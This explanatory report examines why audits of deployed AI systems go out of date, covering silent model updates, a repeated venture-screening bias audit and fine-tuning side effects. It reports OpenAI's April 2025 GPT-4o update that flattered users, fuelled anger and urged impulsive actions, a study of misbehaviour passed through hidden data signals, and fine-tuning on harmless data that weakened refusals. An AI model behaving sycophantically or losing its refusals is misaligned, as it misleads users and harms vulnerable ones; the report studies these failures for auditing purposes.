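# Why audits of deployed AI systems go out of date: model updates, retrieval and tools

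## What an audit describes and what can change after it

An audit of an AI system is a systematic test against a stated standard, and other people rely on the result. The standard may concern bias, safety, accuracy or security. Since July 2023, for instance, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year.

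That arrangement works if the tool stays roughly the same for a year, but AI systems often don't. The model's supplier may retrain or replace the model, and the product's developer may rewrite its instructions or connect it to new documents. Outside services that the product depends on also change on their own schedules. An audit done in March therefore describes how the system behaved in March, which may differ from how it behaves later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

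There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. It classed 105 of the papers as mainly about how well agents behave in tests, and only 14 as mainly about whether evidence from such tests still holds later. It calls this problem "evidence decay".

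### The parts of a deployed system

A retailer might offer customers an assistant that answers questions about orders and refunds. It rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training its own, and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains a model name and some text, and the provider's servers return an answer. The retailer is the deployer because it puts the rented model to use.

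The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each next piece of text is. Training sets these weights, and a provider can change them later by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to make the model better at coding or more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

The retailer then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every customer's message. The system also has settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Filters screen incoming or outgoing messages. Retrieval fetches documents from a private collection or the web and adds them to the model's input before it answers. For example, when a customer asks about returns, the model also receives the retailer's current returns policy.

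Tools let the assistant take actions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model generates a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling external tools. The operator of a tool publishes its name, a description and the inputs it takes, and the application passes these to the model. A description written by another company therefore becomes part of the model's input.

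The harness is the software that connects all these parts. It builds the prompts, keeps the context, sets the defaults and runs the tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also lists recovering from failures and deciding when to stop among its functions. Answering one customer question may take several model calls. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical company application that uses separate calls to run a safety check, classify the request, rewrite the query, answer from retrieved documents and format the reply. Each call has its own prompt, and a new model may respond differently to any of them.

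"Deployed system" here means everything that shapes an answer: weights, system prompt, settings, filters, retrieval sources, tools and harness. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calls roughly the same thing a "configured system" and argues that deployment decisions should be about this whole system, because a model with a good benchmark score can still be connected to a tool that moves money.

An audit that tests only the model can miss a good deal of what affects a system's performance. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, and the fit between particular models and harnesses for another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the fit together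 accounted for 40%, and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.36 under the worst harness and 0.80 under the best. However, these were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and swapping a whole harness is a bigger change than most updates.

### Behaviour with a date on it

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to turn an input into an output or action, not a company or government policy. For language models the rule is probabilistic, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

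Some authors treat the model alone as the policy. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, draw the line further out. Their policy gives the probability of an action given an observation, and it depends on the weights, the generation settings, the prompt template and the program that converts the model's text into an action. For audits the wider definition is the useful one. Extended to the retailer's assistant, with a date attached, it reads:

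$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x;\ W_t, S_t, G_t, F_t, R_t, T_t, H_t)$$

Here x is a customer's request and y the answer or action. The other letters stand for the weights, system prompt, settings, filters, retrieval sources, tools and harness in force at time t. These are updated at different times, so on a given Friday the weights may date from January, the system prompt from Tuesday and the returns rules in the document collection from that morning. An auditor who tests the assistant that Friday samples from the policy this combination produces. If the same request has different output probabilities at a later date, the policy is non-stationary.

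Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so part of the system changes with use. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) edited an agent's description of itself to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original text. A second model rated how strongly the decisive style showed. The rating was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration, so roughly two thirds of the shift remained. The evidence is limited, since the experiment used only five tasks and a model as judge, but the mechanism is clear. Restoring one part to its audited version does not restore the audited behaviour if another part has changed since the audit.

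### Who changes what

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into a model layer, a system layer (prompts, filters, retrieval, tools and request routing) and a surface layer (differences between a provider's chatbot and its API). Who made a change also matters to someone with an old audit, because often nobody else knows about it.

| Layer | Examples of a change | Who can make it |
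|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning; a newer model; storage of the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) | The model provider, or another company that hosts the model |
| Harness, with prompt, settings and filters | A rewritten system prompt; a new default; an added safety filter | The deployer, and the provider for its own filters and defaults |
| Retrieval | New or edited documents; a different search ranking | The deployer, and for web pages anyone who publishes one |
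| Tools | A new tool; a reworded description; different data in the reply | The deployer, or the third party that operates the tool |

The deployer controls perhaps half of the items in this table and can monitor few of the others. *KYA* (2026) proposes software that fingerprints an agent's declared configuration and alerts an operator when the fingerprint changes. The software detects a one-line edit to the system prompt but, according to the paper, does not detect a model change on the provider's side, a tool that returns different data, or a changed document collection.

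A change in one layer can also affect others. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) contrasts older computer systems, whose core interfaces have stayed stable for decades, with AI agents, whose models, tool formats, protocols such as MCP and reusable skill packs are all still changing. In one of its scenarios, an upgraded model formats its output slightly differently, and the program that reads the output crashes repeatedly even though nobody changed that program.

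Even on the same day, one model name can refer to different systems. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI, a hosting company, discloses the precision at which it serves the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not. An audit of a model through one host is weak evidence about the same model on another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that every certification state the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it is based on.

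### Different questions, and luck

A worse result on a second test does not prove that anyone changed the system. The failure rate that users experience depends on two things, the policy and the mix of requests:

$$p_t = \sum_x D_t(x)\,\pi_t(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

where D is the share of each kind of request at time t. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives wrong advice on 1 in 1,000 ordinary returns and on 1 in 20 returns of damaged goods from abroad. If the damaged goods make up 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If they grow to 20%, it is about 1.1%, seven times higher, with the system exactly as the auditor left it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list several ways in which the mix can move: the incoming data shift, users adapt to the outputs they get, and people find uses that nobody planned for. The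 remedy for this is a new set of test prompts. Asking the provider what it changed would be a waste of time.

Scores also vary by chance, so two runs of the same policy on the same prompts will give somewhat different results. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces this variation, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this holds only while the version stays the same. Neither setting prevents a version change. Judging a difference between two audits therefore requires knowing how much the scores vary when the system hasn't changed. Facchini, who ran a venture-screening audit twice, a year apart, added a repeat after five weeks to measure this. The repeat isolates chance variation only if the provider changed nothing in those five weeks, which an outsider can't check.

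### What a clean result licenses

Suppose an auditor sends the assistant 1,000 independent prompts, drawn from the same mix that customers send, and finds no failures. The true failure rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 tries is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

and this drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on the test date was below about 0.3%. The shortcut for any large number of clean trials n is 3/n.

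*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. The system had no failures in 604 cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to the mixture of prompts and models tested. For a system that runs on another company's models, it would help to include the test date as well, because the company may update them.

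At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 expected failures daily. Now the provider ships an update. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are: it is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Let d be this distance between the joint distribution of prompts and answers before the update and the same distribution after it. "The assistant fails" is one such event, so its probability can have risen by at most d:

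$$p_{\text{after}} \le p_{\text{before}} + d$$

If d is 2%, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 2.3%, or from 3,000 failures a day to 23,000. The bound rises because the old test places no tighter limit on the new system, not because anyone has observed more failures.

This bound is a worst case because it assumes that all of the probability that moved went from acceptable answers to failures. Many changes don't affect the audited property. For example, if an update makes every reply open with a different greeting, nearly every answer is a different string of text and d is close to 100%. The bound is then useless, even though the refund advice is as good as before.

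A coarser measure avoids this. *RADE* (2026) sorts each response into one of a few outcomes, such as answering, abstaining, passing the case to a human or authorizing an action, and measures the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different outcomes. If each version always gives the same outcome for the same request, this share is exactly the distance d for those outcomes. The share of requests that end in a refund the assistant should have passed to a human then cannot have risen by more than d. A nonzero value is not a failure in itself, since the update may have improved the assistant, but someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. The measure misses refund advice that goes from right to wrong, because both responses count as "answering", so the paper adds a separate check of correctness, which is in effect part of a new audit.

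### Drift, silent updates and temporal validity

Whether a model provider's customer can notice a change depends partly on the model name in the request. A snapshot identifier, which often includes a date, is meant to refer to one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider points to newer versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

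Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change behind a model identifier. In version drift, the identifier still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model. Anthropic did this openly on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the identifier. Google, for example, announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. An outsider cannot tell from the outputs alone which kind of change has happened, because statistical tests can at best detect that something changed.

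Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. Both kinds of drift can be silent or announced. The Anthropic and Google changes were not silent, because each company published a date. According to Facchini, OpenAI mentions in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but it gives no dates. Any such change that alters behaviour is a silent update under the definition, despite the general warning.

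The temporal validity of an audit result is the period during which it accurately describes what the audited identifier returns. Facchini treats it as a property of the result rather than the model, which seems right because one update can invalidate a finding about refusals without affecting a finding about arithmetic. Srivastava proposes recording an expiry date and a list of dependencies for each piece of evidence, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. No one has yet tested the scheme in practice.

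The definition is a little too narrow for the retailer because it covers only the model identifier. Editing the system prompt or adding a document to the returns collection can make an audit of the assistant inaccurate, even if the rented model doesn't change.

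## A fairness audit repeated after a year

Repeating an audit later is the direct way to find out how long its result lasts. Few researchers have done this. The best-known early attempt dates from 2023, and the dispute over what it measured also applies to later attempts.

### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. The share of its programming solutions that ran and passed the tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

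*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a rebuttal from AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It also tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". On this account, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed. The programming score also fell for a similar reason. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the automatic judge rejected the result.

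Chen and colleagues answered both points in a later version of the paper. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's programming score rose from 52% to 70% between the two model versions. With composite numbers added to the other task, its accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The 84% score makes it unlikely that the March version was only guessing, since always answering "prime" gets about half of an evenly mixed set right. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

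The critics were right that a change in answer format is not a loss of ability, but that distinction matters less for an audit, which describes behaviour. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code exactly as returned would have seen most of it fail in June, however good the code inside the formatting marks was. AI as Normal Technology accepted this and warned that such changes make it hard to build reliable products. The programmer Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

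In the 2023 paper, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a survey of opinion questions changed between March and June. To see how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real difference. Many later studies left out this kind of check, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

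But OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so an audit of one shouldn't be expected to describe the other. Auditors face a harder problem when behaviour changes under the same model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests run under the same API model names in August and October 2025, using simulated users who drift into delusion. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, but GPT-5 went from showing roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour to about the reverse. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only 14 prompts, the August figures come from another group's benchmark, and, according to Kaplan, the GPT-5 name was an alias.

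### The venture-screening audit

Facchini tested a dated model snapshot and used far more data. The prompt gives the model the role of an experienced venture capitalist and includes a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool. The model returns a decision on whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, matching pronouns and university vary.

The audit uses 36 names, three female and three male for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. It also uses two universities from each of three countries, pairing Harvard with Utah, Oxford with Sussex, and Tsinghua with the Harbin Institute of Technology. Every name appears with every university, which makes 216 founders. Each founder goes to the model 25 times, so auditing one model with one pitch takes 5,400 calls. Facchini ran four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September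 2026, then ran six models again on 18 and 19 October, each with six different pitches. The total came to 248,400 calls.

From each run Facchini estimated nine effects: elite against non-elite university, female against male, each of the other five groups against White Americans, and Chinese and British universities against American ones. The unit is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the amounts:

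$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{y}_{\text{non-elite}}}{s}$$

where s is the standard deviation, pooled over both groups. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In September 2025 GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and the spread was about €36,000, so d was 0.47.

Facchini does not call this premium unfair, since investors may have economic reasons to favour an elite degree. The experiment needed an effect clearly larger than chance variation so that a change in it would be visible.

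### The same identifier, one year later

Only one of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same name and through the same route. The requests on both dates used the snapshot identifier gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and the prompt files are identical byte for byte. The table gives the nine effects as Cohen's d. The last two columns give p-values for the change between the two Septembers, corrected for the number of tests.

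| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, by call | p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | <0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
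| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

Four of the nine effects changed significantly when each call was treated as an independent observation, but none did when each name was. Both columns are based on the same data.

The French premium shows why this matters. In each run 900 calls carried a French name, but there were only six French names. If GPT-4.1 happens to give large sums to "Pierre Thomas", the 150 calls with that name measure the same quirk 150 times. They say a lot about Pierre Thomas and much less about French founders. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much such repetition inflates the variance of an average:

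$$1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here n is the number of calls per name and ρ is the correlation between calls that share a name. In the 2025 run, the average amounts for names of the same group and gender had a standard deviation of €4,643, compared with the €2,677 expected from chance alone. The variance was therefore about three times what independent calls would give. With 150 calls per name, a correlation of only 0.013 is enough to cause this. For comparisons between groups of names, the 5,400 calls gave about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

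This affects the elite premium less, because every name appears with both kinds of university, so the effects of individual names mostly cancel out. But the premium's change over the year still varied from name to name. By Facchini's calculation, the analysis by name could reliably detect a change of about 0.18 in this premium, and the analysis by call a change of 0.10. The observed change was 0.10, so the analysis by name was too weak to settle whether the premium had really fallen, and its p-value of 0.585 is not evidence that the premium stayed the same. A separate equivalence test could rule out a change as large as 0.20, but not one of 0.10.

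Correcting for multiple tests raises the p-values further. A low p-value is more likely to occur by chance when there are nine tests, so the Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight and so on. For the French result, the correction raised the by-name p-value from 0.015 to 0.131.

Which column to use depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The column that counts calls is enough to check whether GPT-4.1 still treats these 36 names as it did, but a regulator who wants to make a claim about French founders in general has to use the column that counts names.

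The main evidence for a change is a joint test of all nine effects, clustered by name, which gives p = 0.005. A joint test can detect a change even when, as here, every single test fails to, because several moderate shifts can add up to a pattern that chance would rarely produce. The p-value may be somewhat too small. According to *GYROval*, the usual formula for clustered data understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, and here there are 36. Facchini used a resampling method designed for this problem on the single effects but reports no such result for the joint test. The five group effects are also all measured against the same six White American names, so a change in how the model treated those names would move all five at once.

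The fall in the elite premium was also mostly confined to the American pair. The gap between Harvard and Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the gap between Oxford and Sussex barely changed, from €16,986 to €16,524, and the small Chinese gap didn't change either. An auditor who tested only the British pair would have reported that the model was stable. Facchini looked at this split after the fact and presents it as exploratory.

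### What the five-week repeat adds

Facchini uses the October run of GPT-4.1 as a null test. The elite premium changed by about 0.01 over those five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. The effects of French names, Han Chinese names and British universities also changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The effects for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names changed by similar amounts over both periods, so their yearly changes may be ordinary variation.

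One repeat gives only a rough idea of ordinary variation, and the elite premiums of two other models changed more in the same five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. With identifiers and settings unchanged, the premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

The Claude change remained statistically significant in the analysis by name (p = 0.009 after correction), but the run was unusual. The first five rounds of calls took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, and the share of answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% in September to 28.2% in October. Something on Anthropic's side may have changed, but Facchini cannot tell a lasting change from noise with only one repeat. GPT-5.6 Sol looks simply unstable, because its premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the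 September run.

The 2025 records are also incomplete, because Facchini's software did not save the model name that providers return with each answer. Billing records roughly match the number of calls for the three models other than GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's records no longer go back that far. The claim that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers therefore rests on the program that sent the requests, which specified that snapshot. Nobody can now check whether OpenAI's servers answered with a different model.

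The names are also a weak point. GPT-4o generated them, and Facchini did not check which gender or origin people or software would infer from them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group produced only partly overlapping changes in the answers. In Facchini's data, dropping one name reversed the sign of at least one group effect in 13 of 16 runs, though only where the effect was small. The elite premium doesn't have this problem, because the university signals elite status.

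### Successor models

The companies that used the other three models had to move to something else. Facchini therefore compared each of the four 2025 models with the model its provider offered in September 2026. In every pair, the nine effects, taken together, differed significantly between the old and new models. The elite premium was positive in every model.

The bias changed form most clearly in DeepSeek's models, shifting from how much founders received towards whether they were funded at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 invested in 59% of cases and funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the others. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, invested in 74% of cases and funded elite founders 33 points more often. Among founders who were funded, the gap in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk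 by two thirds. If a refusal counts as zero euros, the average gap more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

Cohen's d can be a misleading measure of bias here because it divides the gap by the spread of the amounts. Between Mistral's two models, the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the newer model's amounts were much less spread out.

Facchini could test the old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI, because GPT-4.1 was still available. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the old model's figures were a year older than the new one's, so part of the difference could have arisen while the old model was still in service. The OpenAI figures suggest how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite gap was €12,021 larger than GPT-4.1's on the same day, but only €8,037 larger than GPT-4.1's from the year before. Even the same-day difference was not statistically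 significant after correction for multiple tests.

This confounding hardly matters to someone with an old audit. If a fund audited DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025 and uses its successor today, its audit describes the wrong behaviour, whether the behaviour changed at the switch or before it. The confounding does matter for working out the cause, and so for deciding whether the date or the switch should trigger a new audit.

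### Six pitches

All of these results come from one pitch, about language learning. In October 2026 Facchini added five more: delivery routing, bookkeeping, energy monitoring in buildings, physiotherapy exercises and second-hand children's clothes. Across the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, the elite premium was positive in 35 and statistically significant in 33, treating names as the unit of analysis and correcting for 36 tests. The three combinations without a significant premium all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

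This is the most convincing test of the three because Facchini wrote down the expected direction in a plan before the first call. However, the plan was private, and the analysis that produced the figure of 33 departs from it in several ways, such as counting refusals as zero. The planned outcome, analysed by name, also gave 33. Some cases were borderline, and Facchini puts the true count between 32 and 34.

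The size of the premium varied much more than its sign. Except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the sign changed, the premium differed between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 within a single model. Over the year, GPT-4.1's premium on the original pitch fell by a factor of about 1.3. An auditor who reworded the task between two audits could therefore find a larger difference than the one measured over the year. The pitches ran in the same order every time, so some of the variation between them may have come from the time of the call.

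### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini combines these results in a theory of evidence anchoring, in which how long an audit stays valid depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls the model. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when that model changes, so it knows when its audit stops applying, but a company that rents a model does not. Facchini calls evidence "misanchored" when it refers to one rented model but a whole class of models shares the property. The next model still has the property, but the audit expires whenever the provider makes a change, with zero to six months' notice.

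The theory predicts that the bias will persist from model to model but that its measured size and form will change, and both happened. In 16 runs of the original pitch on ten models from five providers, the elite premium was always positive but ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

This is a fairly weak test of the theory. Facchini formed the theory after seeing the data from both Septembers, and says so openly. The elite premium was also a favourable choice. The test case was required to be a property present across all models, so finding it in all of them is not very surprising. The other prediction is easy to satisfy because it requires only that the effects differ, in any direction and by any amount.

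Other researchers provide better support for persistence. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score otherwise identical candidates out of ten. All four scored candidates from MIT higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, by 0.3 points on average, while the origin of the candidate's name made no significant difference. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review scientific papers and found that it scored the same paper lower for quality when its authors came from a less prestigious university.

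But not every bias persists like this. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. An auditor who had tested GPT-3.5 and assumed that later models shared its bias would have had the direction wrong for most of them. Howell and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because developers have trained their models against racial and gender bias but not against favouring famous universities. If so, the theory needs to specify that a bias persists until developers decide to remove it.

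This matters for one of Facchini's main proposals, auditing classes of models instead of single ones. Such an audit would have correctly shown whether the elite premium exists but not how large it is, and audit standards often limit the size of a bias. Under a rule that allowed a premium of up to 0.20, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed in September 2026 and passed five weeks later.

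## Fine-tuning updates that changed more than intended

Facchini could measure changes in rented models but could not explain them, because only the providers know what they changed. After its April 2025 update of GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI described the update and the tests it had passed, which providers rarely do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending the GPT‑4o update to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap, without changing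 the model's weights. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI makes such updates in two stages. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

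Training on users' ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

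OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the new signals have weights w₁ and w₂, the candid reply leads by

$$0.2 - 0.3\,(w_1 + w_2)$$

With only one new signal, at a weight of 0.4, the candid reply still scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one, so testing either change alone would have found nothing wrong. With both signals, the candid reply scores 0.04 lower, and training starts to favour flattery.

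OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just begun to use as a reward in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users.

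Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. How much weight the testers' hunch deserved is hard to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

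Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to list known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outside auditor who had approved ChatGPT in March on maths, coding and resistance to malicious users would probably have approved it again on 26 April.

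### Why a narrow update spreads

A model has no separate compartment for each task. The same weights produce refund advice, computer code and refusals, so training that changes them for one purpose can affect the others. Fine-tuning moves the weights θ in small steps that reduce a loss L, which measures error on the training examples. Let B be some other behaviour, such as the probability of refusing a dangerous request. To a first approximation, one step of size η changes it by

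$$\Delta B \approx -\eta\,\nabla B(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

The two gradients are the directions in which B and L change fastest. Their product is zero only if the step that improves the task leaves B unchanged, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to ensure this. It also does nothing to restore B after a change, because the loss covers only the training examples. The product can be positive or negative, so a side effect can also be an improvement.

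OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear, harmless case of a trained habit spreading beyond its intended setting. OpenAI used a dedicated reward signal to train its models to adopt ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, and the signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy system prompt, yet during training, use of the creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

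The habit also passed to GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with these creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which models' own outputs become training examples. OpenAI could trace the habit because it had the training records and a word that is easy to count. A shift in how readily a model agrees with users would be harder to trace because no particular word marks it.

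Inspecting the training data beforehand does not reliably catch unintended changes. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, researchers trained a model on number sequences generated by a misbehaving model. The newly trained model could pick up the misbehaviour even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect of a dataset also depends on the model trained on it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning on desired behaviour and found that they could end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on earlier.

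### Harmless data and lost refusals

Most research on the side effects of fine-tuning concerns refusals. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. Both models gave harmful responses more often afterwards, although the data was innocuous.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a similar experiment on two newer small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model five times per dataset, changing only the random seed, and then sent it 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended partly on the seed. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with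 another. A company that repeats a fine-tuning run on the same data therefore gets a somewhat different model, which an audit of the first one doesn't cover.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. The share rose much less, so the cause seems to be the new content or format of the answers rather than the mechanics of training.

A year later, the same Canadian research group reached a milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four models using LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. Where the task had checkable answers, they picked the version that performed best on it, as a customer would. The table gives the percentage of responses to 1,840 unsafe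 prompts that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as harmful.

| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes/no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
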